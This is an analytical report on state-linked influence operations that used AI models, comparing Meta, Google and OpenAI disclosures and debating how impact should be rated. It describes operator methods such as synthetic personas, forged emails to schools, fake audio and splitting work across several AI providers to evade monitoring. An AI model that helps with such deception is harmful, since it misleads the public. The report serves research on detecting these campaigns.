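The Iranian operation began on X in 2024. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it began targeting English speakers on Meta's platforms in the summer of 2025, and Meta removed it in the last quarter of that year. Meta describes the operation as caught in its infancy. That is accurate for Meta's own services, where the network had not yet found a real audience, but Meta could do nothing about the accounts on X.

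Another Iranian group, the International Union of Virtual Media, has responded to years of removals by leaving Meta's platforms. Franklin and colleagues traced its activity from 2013 to the 2024 American election and found that its recent campaigns did not use them at all. Meta counts this as a success, and the group has lost access to a very large audience. But the group kept making websites aimed at other countries, including Turkey, so the removals did not end the operation.

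### From quarterly to twice-yearly reports

In December 2025, Meta announced that it would publish threat reports twice a year instead of quarterly, to allow deeper analysis and cover more kinds of threat. Meta's list of disruptions has no entry between its May and December 2025 reports. The March 2026 report covered influence networks that Meta had removed between October and December 2025, so the public waited at least ten weeks to read about each removal, and more than five months for the earliest.

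Meta removes an operation's accounts before it publishes a report, so the delay does not keep the operation online. But people who followed a fake news page may not learn who ran it until the report comes out. In 2024, Meta sometimes published urgent cases separately, as it did in October with a network in Moldova. The list, last updated in May 2026, includes no such notice for 2025 or 2026.

Meta tries to report every coordinated network it removes, whereas Anthropic chose its nine cases because they were notable. Meta's reports are therefore better evidence of what a typical detected operation looks like.

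### Doppelganger's new methods

Doppelganger, the Russian operation whose comments on 9GAG drew mostly downvotes in 2024, has faced Meta's countermeasures for longer than most operations. Meta first reported it in 2022 and attributed it to two Russian companies, one of them the Social Design Agency. At first it sent readers to copies of real news sites. By late 2024, it was mostly buying large numbers of ads that put short text over an image and linked to nothing, which Meta calls "memes to nowhere". Meta says its systems usually block these ads before anyone sees them.

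In late January 2026, the ads stopped for more than a month. In March, the operators began running ads in a new target country, Hungary, where an election was approaching. They accused the opposition party Tisza of planning to enrich its own circle with European money. Meta detected the campaign and removed it before the vote. In late May, the operators resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel, which they had also targeted before the pause.

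The people behind Doppelganger were meanwhile running smaller campaigns with different methods.

| Who ran it | Target | Method | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Design Agency | The EU and Ukraine | Fake news brands, and ads that led to them through a chain of redirects | 1,300 on Facebook |
| ANO Dialog, an organization founded by Moscow's city government | Armenia's election in June 2026, and Armenians abroad | Invented media brands, real news articles and AI-generated characters | 9,600 on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram |
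| ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm | Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries | Slanted opinion surveys, with the results advertised as statistics | 8,000 on Facebook and 900 on Instagram |

The last of these campaigns, in the United States, promoted Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president. The operators placed flattering articles on websites that publish for payment and advertised real Reuters and Politico articles about him. At the same time, they ran a survey to find out whether Americans viewed Dmitriev positively. If they repeated the survey, they may know better than Meta whether the campaign changed anyone's mind.

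Franklin and colleagues conclude that disruption moves threats around and raises their costs but rarely ends them. They also argue that constant pressure lowers the quality and reach of Doppelganger's campaigns. The figures only partly support the second claim. The ads with no links built no audience, while the Armenian campaign had up to 20,000 followers. Blocking the crude ads may have pushed the operators toward methods that work better. Even so, 20,000 followers is a small return for organizations of this size, and some of the followers may be fake.

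Meta does not say whether it removed the Armenian campaign before or after the vote. It removed the Hungarian one before the election, along with a separate Russian network of fake Hungarian and Ukrainian news pages that had 15,200 followers. That network had created some of its Pages months in advance and posted real news on them. It renamed them all at once just before it began campaigning, which gave Meta little time to react.

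### What AI added

After the 2024 elections, Meta reported that AI-generated content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. By August 2026, Franklin and colleagues identified some use of generative AI in every influence network they reported. The two findings measure different things, because a network counts as using AI even if it only used it to make a profile photo. But Meta also wrote that AI had gone from an occasional tactic to a nearly standard one within a year.

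Meta reports that operators now build "full-stack synthetic personas", invented people whose face, video, biography and published work all match. Operators have also begun to automate production and posting. The Israeli operation, for example, connected its fake accounts to an AI company's service to write comments suited to each post. Generated video is now widely used too. The Armenian campaign made videos of characters who matched their profile pictures, which would once have taken a lot of work.

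These gains are in labor and appearance. In December 2025, Franklin and colleagues wrote that operators could now do without cartoonists, designers, writers and translators, but that this had not made their operations more successful. They attributed the lack of improvement to early detection. The later report does not repeat the claim about success, but it maintains that Meta's detection methods still work.

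The Burke Institute, Meta's example of the synthetic persona, had hardly any followers. A network run by a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria had about 500 on Instagram, although it used language models to write original articles for its fake news sites. The Pakistani network had 64,000 Page followers. It used AI to find targets, wrote posts in English and Urdu, and published interviews by photorealistic but fictitious journalists. Meta does not say how many followers the network had before it adopted these tools, so the report does not show whether they helped.

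The spread of AI has made that question harder to answer. When only some networks used AI, researchers could compare their audiences with those of the others. Now that all the networks in Meta's reports use it, researchers need to compare the same network before and after it adopted AI, as Wack and colleagues did for DC Weekly.

Meta argues that detection still works because it looks for behavior and technical traces instead of judging whether text or images seem fake. A perfect AI-generated portrait does not hide that fifty accounts share a device or post in the same minute. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence comes from networks that Meta caught, so any network that AI had helped to escape would be missing. Meta also needed outside help with two of the heaviest AI users in its reports. OpenAI provided the lead on the Burke Institute, and another company Meta does not name provided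 the lead on the Pakistani network.

Meta also passes information to AI developers. In 2025, it told OpenAI about a Russian network that posed as local news sources in Africa and used AI-generated content. OpenAI then investigated and removed the operators from its services. Franklin and colleagues explain that a developer may need such a tip because operators often divide their work among several companies' models. The results appear together on a social platform. This weakens the case for relying on a developer's own monitoring, which may find an operation only after someone else has seen the finished content.

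### Google's bulletins

Google, which owns YouTube, publishes much shorter accounts. Each entry in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) gives the number of channels removed, their language and political slant, and usually the country behind them. The entries add up to about 18,500 YouTube channels for April to June. A single Chinese network accounts for almost half of these (9,173).

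The bulletin doesn't report view counts, subscriber counts or advertising, so it can't show whether the 18,500 channels reached more people than the 50 videos of Stop News. One campaign lost 992 channels for supporting an Indian party and another lost a single channel for supporting Iran, but the single channel may have had the larger audience. The bulletin also doesn't report whether the operators used AI.

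The numbers are more useful as evidence of persistence. Google removed 1,763 channels from the Chinese network in April, 5,090 in May and 2,320 in June. Some may have been old channels that Google had only just found, but the pattern suggests that the operator replaces the channels it loses. The bulletin also covers many domestic campaigns, in India, Indonesia, South Korea and elsewhere, while AI developers' reports have concentrated on Russia, China and Iran.

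### Meta as an AI developer

Meta also develops language models. For years it released its Llama models for anyone to download, which meant it could not see how people used them. But *Life After Llama* describes Meta's newer Muse Spark model as proprietary, so operators have to use it through Meta's own services.

If an operator uses Muse Spark to write posts for Facebook, Meta can in principle see both the request and the audience, whereas in the Burke case OpenAI and Meta could only do so together. Meta has not yet published such a case. In its December 2025 report, it left out misuse of its own AI products and promised more later. The August 2026 report covers suspicious requests to Meta AI, the company's chatbot, but only those related to hacking. Nearly 92% of the flagged requests involved developing ways to exploit security flaws.

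Meta's rules for releasing models do not cover persuasion either. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control over AI. Persuasion is also missing from its list of risks that need more research, which includes nuclear weapons and AI that operates drones or other machinery.

Meta's criteria for including a risk are close to those OpenAI used when it dropped persuasion. Meta adds that some catastrophic harms develop gradually or can be partly repaired, and that it handles them through "other safety and integrity processes". Influence operations fit that description, and removing networks is the obvious process for them. Meta thus relies on disruption much as OpenAI does. It is better placed to do so because it can delete the accounts and cut off their access to an audience, though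 only on its own platforms.

Under cybersecurity, Meta considers whether a model could run fraud on a huge scale. One of the abilities it lists is creating and managing tens of thousands of realistic social media accounts that evade detection, which a large influence operation could also use. If a model had this ability, Meta might have to add safeguards before release, and these could hinder political operators as well as scammers. But a model that argued unusually well and could not manage such accounts would not trigger these safeguards.

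The framework still allows Meta to release a model for download. In the areas the framework covers, Meta says it will test such a model on the assumption that skilled adversaries will train it further. The framework does not require this test for persuasion.

Meta applied these rules to Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026. According to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons and for cybersecurity. It released the model after adding safeguards that it judged sufficient in those areas. The earlier *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* treats broader content safety as outside the risks that the framework governs. The framework would not have required Meta to delay a Muse Spark model, however persuasive the model was.

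## The June 2026 report on data centers: a reporter with a stake

On June 10, 2026, OpenAI published a threat report about two influence operations that probably came from China. In one, the operators told Americans that AI data centers were raising their electricity bills. Hardly anyone had seen the posts. OpenAI has a stake in the subject because it needs many more data centers. It alone decided to publicize the case, and outsiders could check only part of its report.

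### The two campaigns

OpenAI named one cluster of ChatGPT accounts "Data Center Bandwagon". It thought the users were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. They wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked for short English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. They also asked for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. They used the strips, which drew on an article in a real regional newspaper, to argue that AI was raising the auction price at the expense of households. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results alongside links to real news stories.

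The same users also targeted Chinese people abroad. They posed as immigrants in the United States, such as students, mothers and clerks, and had ChatGPT write messages urging a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel to talk about American failures. They asked ChatGPT to edit a work report that explained how to build lasting personas on Facebook and keep backup accounts ready.

The other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that attacked American tariffs as a bid to dominate technology. The users told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also requested posts in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan, as well as large batches of Chinese comments, some of them antisemitic. Their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them. OpenAI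 linked the cluster to X accounts that had complained since late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been compromised.

OpenAI rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale, and most of the posts it found had little or no engagement. It is unclear whether the rating covers both campaigns. On OpenAI's website, *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) includes the rating, but *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) does not. The latter mentions posts on multiple platforms, which would normally mean Category Two. CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2. The difference matters little for the harm done, since neither category involves any spread to outsiders.

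### Why OpenAI published

OpenAI wrote that the case was significant because of what Chinese operators were testing, "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion." It compared the campaigns with earlier ones against producers of rare earths, an industry China dominates. In 2022, the Spamouflage network used fake accounts to attack Lynas, which planned a processing plant in Texas, and then a Canadian and an American company. If operators are now doing the same to AI companies, an early warning could help others recognize a better-run attempt.

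Ben Nimmo, who wrote the report, had once advised investigators to keep a Category One operation under observation until they were sure who was behind it. OpenAI published its findings on this one while describing its attribution only as likely. It had already banned the accounts, so it had less to gain from waiting. But publication brought the campaign far more attention than its operators had.

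Nimmo was careful not to overstate what the case proved. He told reporters that "the debate existed already" and described the views of many participants on both sides as reasonable and sincerely held. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) still presents the report as evidence that some countries will use deception to stop their rivals from building AI. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it had not read the report but opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026).

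### The conflict of interest

OpenAI published the report during a political dispute over China's role in opposition to data centers. Five days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) described industry groups that blamed China for the opposition, and opponents who said the industry was using China as a bogeyman. In a Gallup survey that May, 71% of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities. Republican leaders of a House committee had already asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign campaigns. On the day OpenAI published the report, Senator Tom Cotton called for an investigation into Chinese influence, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*.

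OpenAI did not endorse the theory that China was behind the opposition to data centers, but Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the report to fuel the claims of people who did. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called it a convenient narrative for technology companies, which could use it to dismiss local objections as foreign manipulation.

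Those objections had a real basis. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* cites Goldman Sachs for a 6.9% rise in electricity prices in the year to February 2026, and TechSpot cites a Bloomberg finding of increases of up to 267% in areas near data centers. It is less certain how much data centers contributed to the rise. *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, a Columbia University white paper, notes considerable debate among experts. OpenAI called the stories about compromised ChatGPT data "entirely false" but did not say the same of the posts about electricity, which were deceptive mainly about who was posting them.

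OpenAI was also reporting an attack on itself. None of the accounts that complained about their data seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI connected them to Tech and Tariffs through their behavior on X. Some reposted a comment that ChatGPT had written for the campaign. Others quoted the same unrelated post as Tech and Tariffs accounts, within a few hours of them. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but X had apparently suspended the accounts that quoted the post, so that example is harder for anyone else to examine.

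OpenAI could have benefited from either a high or a low rating. A high rating would have supported the idea that foreigners were driving the opposition, while a low one made ChatGPT look harmless. OpenAI chose the low rating, and later evidence supports it. If self-interest influenced the report, it more likely affected the choice of subject, since OpenAI gave an entire report to two campaigns that had found almost no audience. The report also came out just as industry groups were blaming China for opposition to data centers, but OpenAI had published threat reports in October and February, so another in June was not unusual.

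### What outsiders could check

OpenAI published screenshots of X posts and three of the hashtags. It did not name the Chinese technology company, and it summarized the users' prompts and work reports instead of releasing them. Readers could confirm that such posts existed, but had to trust OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT had produced them and that the users worked for a government contractor. OpenAI has some good reasons to withhold this material, since prompts can contain private information and too much detail would help operators avoid detection.

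Independent researchers had seen little Chinese activity on the subject. "We haven't found much," Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR in WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Graphika, which had tracked opposition to data centers for a year, told WIRED that Americans were leading the online conversation. These findings are consistent with OpenAI's view of the campaign's impact. They also suggest that the campaign might have gone unnoticed for longer without OpenAI's access to prompts.

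Some corroboration came in late August. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that X had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. At least two of X's example images had also appeared in OpenAI's report, according to TechSpot (2026). But X has a similar conflict of interest, because its owner, Elon Musk, also needs data centers for his AI businesses.

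Linvill then looked for the accounts himself. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he identified at least 59 of them, and that their ninety posts from January got no engagement. He thought X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain a following. A University of Pennsylvania survey found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 percentage points between early spring and August, but posts that got no engagement can't explain that rise. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) reviewed the main claims of foreign influence and judged the effect negligible.

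Outside researchers used to get much more data. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes her former work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. Within a week, the observatory and another research group had published their analysis. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes. The researchers could calculate this because they had the full set. Readers can't tell from a few screenshots whether the examples are typical.

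That arrangement collapsed after Musk bought Twitter and politicians began to attack the research as censorship. DiResta points out that the companies would once have talked to each other, but nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report and X's announcement. OpenAI did not say whether it had told X anything about the case. She also complains that politicians inflated X's 200 accounts to 200,000 and claimed they were manufacturing opposition to data centers. A public dataset would have made that claim easier to refute.

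OpenAI's report came with no such dataset, and the company mentioned no outside review of its attribution or its choice of cases. It did schedule a public livestream for June 25, with 13 minutes for questions to the investigators. OpenAI could disclose more without publishing anyone's prompts, for example by giving researchers the complete list of X accounts it had linked to the campaigns. A fixed rule for publication, like Meta's aim of reporting every network it removes, would also leave OpenAI less freedom to pick the cases that suit it.

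### Domestic campaigns and an automated news site

OpenAI says in the introduction to the June report that its mission requires it to disrupt misuse by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". Commentary on an earlier OpenAI report, posted by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, objects that this focus on foreign enemies leaves out misuse by Americans. OpenAI has published at least one case that was probably American, the 2024 hoax about a supposed Russian bot. But academics, rather than an AI company, exposed a much larger domestic network that year. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to pose as conservatives and reply to real users during American election campaigns.

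A more awkward case for OpenAI emerged in April 2026. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site, The Wire by Acutus. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. Johnston runs The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. He ran all 94 of the site's articles through an AI-text detector, which flagged 69% as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly so. The site's public code also contained a button for generating story drafts and fields for an "AI interviewer". The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway.

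Johnston alleged that the site appeared to receive money from Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state regulation of AI and whose main funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. About 15% of the site's articles covered AI, often with arguments that the group also makes. He found only four posts on X that linked to the site. The president of Novus, a public relations firm, had written or shared two of them. Novus's listed clients include the consultancy Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.

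The evidence of automation is strong, but the evidence about money is circumstantial. Johnston qualified his claim with "if I'm right", and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* said the links were not conclusive proof. Johnston also did not establish which company's model wrote the articles.

On June 1, nine days before the data center report, OpenAI addressed its relationship with the group in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The statement says that the company has given nothing to super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), that Brockman's support is personal, and that OpenAI does not direct the group or have visibility into its operations. It also condemns astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as grassroots opinion) but does not mention Acutus.

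In Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, a spokesman for Leading the Future said the group had never received OpenAI funding. OpenAI acknowledged to Transformer that its political strategist, Chris Lehane, was consulted when the group was starting up, but said he was no longer involved. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, rejects OpenAI's attempts to distance itself from the group and says that Brockman and his wife contributed $25 million of the $75 million raised.

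If Johnston is right about the site, it fits OpenAI's definition of an influence operation, and it seems to have had about as small an audience as the data center campaign. If OpenAI publishes no disruption report on the site, outsiders will have no way to tell why. OpenAI may be keeping quiet to protect an ally, but the operators may also have used another company's model, or OpenAI may have investigated and found no violation.

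### Companies also publish their own tests

A developer running a persuasion test would still have a conflict of interest. It chooses the topics, recruits the participants and decides what score is too high, and a bad result can delay a valuable product. It can also release a model without a safety report, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

Even so, outsiders can check a test more easily than a disruption report. Once a model is available, a university can recruit its own volunteers and repeat the bus-fare experiment, although the results will come too late to influence the release. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the investigation of the data center accounts, because only OpenAI has the prompts. Disruption reports do contain some public evidence, which others used to correct the rating of Stop News, but outsiders can make such corrections only for cases a company has chosen to publish.

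Omissions are also easier to notice in a testing program that covers every major model. Readers of the GPT-6.2 system card can see that it has no persuasion rating. If OpenAI had decided not to publish the data center case, X's announcement in August might still have revealed the fake accounts, but the public would probably not have known that the accounts used text from ChatGPT.

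## Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines: the first operations rated as high impact

Until October 2026, OpenAI had rarely placed an influence operation above Category Two of the Breakout Scale. On October 8 it announced two higher-ranked operations, which *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* names Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Category Five, worked through a research center. Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation in Category Four, worked through invented journalists. Another Russian front, the International Burke Institute, had reached the bottom of Category Three six weeks earlier.

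### The International Burke Institute

Someone registered the Burke Institute's website in February 2025. By July 2026 it listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Nearly all the articles that OpenAI sampled from the site were copies. The site credited one article, on migration, to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. One of its real authors is Kate Hooper, so the operators may have mistaken Howell for her. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, found at least three current and former experts from her own organization, the Council on Foreign Relations, on the list. None of them had heard of the institute.

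The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia and marked down Western countries. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write short posts promoting this material, which they produced by other means. One article called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. OpenAI concluded that a machine had translated the article from a Slavic language.

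Most of the promotional posts had few views. The operation's Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator had ChatGPT write German posts for *Lahme Ente* ("lame duck"), a channel that attacked Ukraine and the German government. If all dozen channels with logos drawn by ChatGPT were that popular, they had 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total, though some people may have followed several channels and some accounts may have been fake.

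OpenAI gave the operation a low Three because it was active on several platforms and showed "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences." The main indication appears to be the follower counts, which are weak evidence of breakout because OpenAI did not report that outsiders had shared the channels' posts. OpenAI had lowered Stop News to a Two for lack of such sharing, so by the same standard the Burke Institute might be a Two too.

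Despite the ban, the institute's website was still online and publishing when Brandt checked about a week after OpenAI's report. The institute had issued an unsigned statement disputing *Le Monde*'s coverage, but it did not respond to UNICEF's denial that the two were partners, and the site still claimed the partnership.

### Dark Clark

Dark Clark takes its name from "Mia Clark", the invented head of the Social Research Center, which said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used Clark's name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay them and give them assignments. OpenAI concluded that the researchers worked in good faith and did not know their employers were Russian. It found more than 60 articles from the center, many containing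 original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

The Burke Institute's copied articles and odd translations helped expose it. A front that pays people for real research leaves fewer such clues. The method is also older than ChatGPT. OpenAI compared the center to a 2020 operation in which Russians linked to the Internet Research Agency, a company that interfered in the 2016 American election, posed as an independent news outlet.

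OpenAI learned about the center's internal workings because the operators used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating and editing documents and, above all, writing reports to an unknown superior. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), some of these reports discussed pay scales and hiring and firing decisions, which persuaded OpenAI that the operators ran the center and were not just watching it. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who checked X's claims about data centers, told NPR that the operators, like many people who use AI, wanted to save themselves work, and that this helped get them caught.

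The reports also described campaigns that had little to do with the center's research.

| Country | What the operators did or claimed | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | Spread a false story that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine; faked audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians | A fact check of a TikTok video in March 2026 |
| Bolivia | Faked audio of a state water company employee who said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz | A government denial during protests in May 2026 |
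| Peru | Emailed schools in May 2026 in the name of Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera | A school event, press stories in Peru and Poland, and a response from a member of the European Parliament |
| Argentina | Claimed credit for anti-government graffiti and a false story that President Javier Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs | Both existed, but earlier findings had linked them to another Russian organization |

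Bandera was a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some Ukrainians admire him, but many Poles despise him. According to the operators, several schools followed the instructions and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported on one event. After a Polish news report on that event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

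In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create the campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which later circulated online.

OpenAI did not name the organization behind Dark Clark, but it saw signs of a connection to Politology, the Russian influence group that Anthropic had found using Claude in the Central African Republic. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organization. They also claimed credit for the Milei story and the graffiti, which earlier findings had linked to Politology. These claims are weaker evidence because the operators also took credit for other events they had not caused. The claims could have come from Politology's own staff or from a competitor that wanted to look equally productive.

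### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. They posed as at least seven invented journalists from Western countries. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets. That number includes syndicated copies, so the operators may have written considerably fewer.

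One of the journalists was "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer. Instagram's transparency page showed that his account was based in Iran, and X's showed that his account there connected through an Android app for West Asia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports both details from OpenAI's screenshots. An editor who looked at these pages might have doubted him.

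Hoskins posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can publish without prior review by staff. The case of Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is more serious. According to NPR, NBC News counted at least 21 articles there by four of the fake authors. The outlet later took down their author pages, but the Daily Kos posts were still up when NPR published its story.

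Few readers reacted to the articles. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but a single article may have reached very few of them. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a company hired to run an influence campaign, but it could not identify the company. If a contractor was responsible, the lack of response may not have mattered much to the people doing the work, since a contractor can show its client a list of 100 published articles whether or not anyone read them.

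Linvill thought AI had contributed more to Bogus Bylines than to Dark Clark. AI gave the operators English that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he said an Iranian operation would have found much harder to produce a few years earlier.

### What earned the high ratings

The outlets that published the Iranian articles repeated the operators' content uncritically, as Category Four requires. But OpenAI describes these outlets as small to medium, whereas Nimmo's example of a Four was the *Los Angeles Times*. The category doesn't distinguish between a national newspaper and a specialist website, so two operations with the same rating can reach very different numbers of readers.

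OpenAI rated the Iranian comments separately, as Category Two. The same people, using the same model on largely the same subject, had produced articles and comments that were rated two categories apart. The comparison is imperfect because the articles were longer and probably better, but the biggest difference was that other people's outlets carried the articles, while the operators had to find their own audience for the comments.

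Dark Clark reached Category Five because a politician responded to the Peruvian school event, according to NPR. OpenAI gave the whole operation one rating, although some of its campaigns spread further than others. Nimmo recommended rating a long operation moment by moment. By that method, only the Peruvian campaign, which spread the furthest and began with a fake email address, would clearly be a Five. The center must have taken the most effort, but it apparently contributed little to the rating.

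The Peruvian campaign arguably even belongs in Category Six, which covers operations with a direct effect on events. At least one school held an event about a foreign nationalist, apparently because the operators told it to. This change in behavior has a clear cause, so it comes closer than most evidence in disruption reports to the standard SKEMA Publika proposed. But one school event is a small effect compared with Nimmo's example of a Six, in which Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador. The member of the European Parliament only suggested a ban on entry, but if Poland had adopted one in response, the operation would plainly have reached the top category.

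The evidence for these ratings is better than the evidence for OpenAI's first rating of Stop News, which was based on partnerships that were probably fictional. In Peru, a news outlet reported on the event, and journalists could find the Iranian articles on the outlets' own websites.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also concluded from the 30 influence operations it had exposed by then that operations that place content in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. This is plausible, but if OpenAI means reach on the Breakout Scale, it is partly true by definition, because publication by mainstream media lifts an operation to Category Four. Counting readers would be a proper test of the claim. For Bogus Bylines, the little evidence available does not suggest a large readership.

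### What an official denial proves

Johnson reads the two high ratings as a sign that the stories had grown so big that authorities had to deny them. The Bolivian denial shows that the rumor had reached the government and that officials thought it worth answering. But posting a denial on Facebook takes little effort. Officials facing street protests might do it after seeing a rumor about the water supply in a few group chats, because even a small chance of panic in La Paz would justify the post.

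A government denial does not show how many people believed the rumor. Signs of belief would be households filling buckets, shops selling out of bottled water or a surge of calls to the water company. Researchers could also compare neighborhoods where the recording circulated with similar ones where it did not. A denial can also spread the rumor further, since some people will first hear it from the government. Investigators who use the denial to measure the operation's success may then be counting attention that the government created.

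A fact check is slightly better evidence that a claim has spread, because fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already circulating. But a fact check does not repeat the claim uncritically, so it would not by itself put the Ecuadorian video in Category Four.

Investigators also have to establish that the operators started the story that officials denied. The operators' own claims are not enough, because they often took credit for other people's work. A script for a fake recording, saved in a ChatGPT account, is much stronger evidence if it matches a recording that later appears online. An AI developer is unusually well placed to find that match, since a social media company would have only the recording.

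The reaction in Poland is hard to interpret for another reason. The politician was on the far right, and hostility to Bandera's admirers is common in Poland, so the story probably gave him a chance to express a view he already held. OpenAI wrote that the fake "both fed on, and fed into, historical tensions between Ukrainians and Poles." It is easy to accept that the fake fed on existing tensions, but one politician's response is not enough to show that it raised them.

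Three days before OpenAI published its report, DiResta (2026) wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remained uncertain whether such campaigns influence public opinion. The two operations support the point about quality, at least for the Iranian articles, but neither provides a measurement of public opinion.

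### Whether a persuasion threshold would have caught them

Persuasive writing played almost no part in Dark Clark's success. A head teacher who receives an email from the education authority follows the instruction without weighing an argument about Ukraine. People who hear a water company employee warn of a shutoff react to who seems to be speaking. In the bus-fare experiment, by contrast, the model has to persuade people with arguments, so a model that changed no one's mind there could still have written the email to the schools.

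A developer could instead test whether people can tell a model's forged letters from genuine ones. That would be closer to what happened in Peru, but it would measure little of the danger a new model adds. Forging a short notice to schools takes modest skill, and people did it long before AI. The operators' advantage came from knowing which authority to imitate and which historical figure would cause trouble.

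Bogus Bylines depended on good writing, but the Iranian articles were roughly at the level of an op-ed. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated that capability medium and allowed the release of models that had it. Stopping the articles would have required a much stricter threshold, which would also have blocked the release of a model that helps honest foreign writers polish their English.

The Iranian case weakens one argument against thresholds, that a model's ability has little effect on audience size. That may hold for posts on X, but an editor reads an article before deciding whether to publish it. If better writing raises the number of articles accepted from 5 to 20 out of 100 submitted, the model has quadrupled the operator's publications without adding any followers. These numbers are invented, but Linvill's comments suggest that something similar happened.

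Operators with access to real outlets would also gain more from a highly persuasive model than operators whose posts nobody sees. The Iranian operators had found places to publish but got little response from readers. If a later model wrote articles that changed many more readers' minds, the same placements would do more harm without raising the Breakout rating.

### What the bans came too late to prevent

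All three operations had been active for months by the time OpenAI exposed them.

| | Burke Institute | Dark Clark | Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dated trace | Website registered in February 2025 | Fact check in Ecuador in March 2026 | Article in July 2025 |
| Later activity | Articles in OpenAI's sample dated up to May 2026 | Bolivian audio and Peruvian emails in May 2026; Polish article on July 2 | More articles after the US-Iran war began in 2026; the latest in October |
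| Latest possible date of the ban | August 25, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI's report | August 25, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 |
| Time from first trace to report | About 18 months | At least 6 months | At least 14 months |

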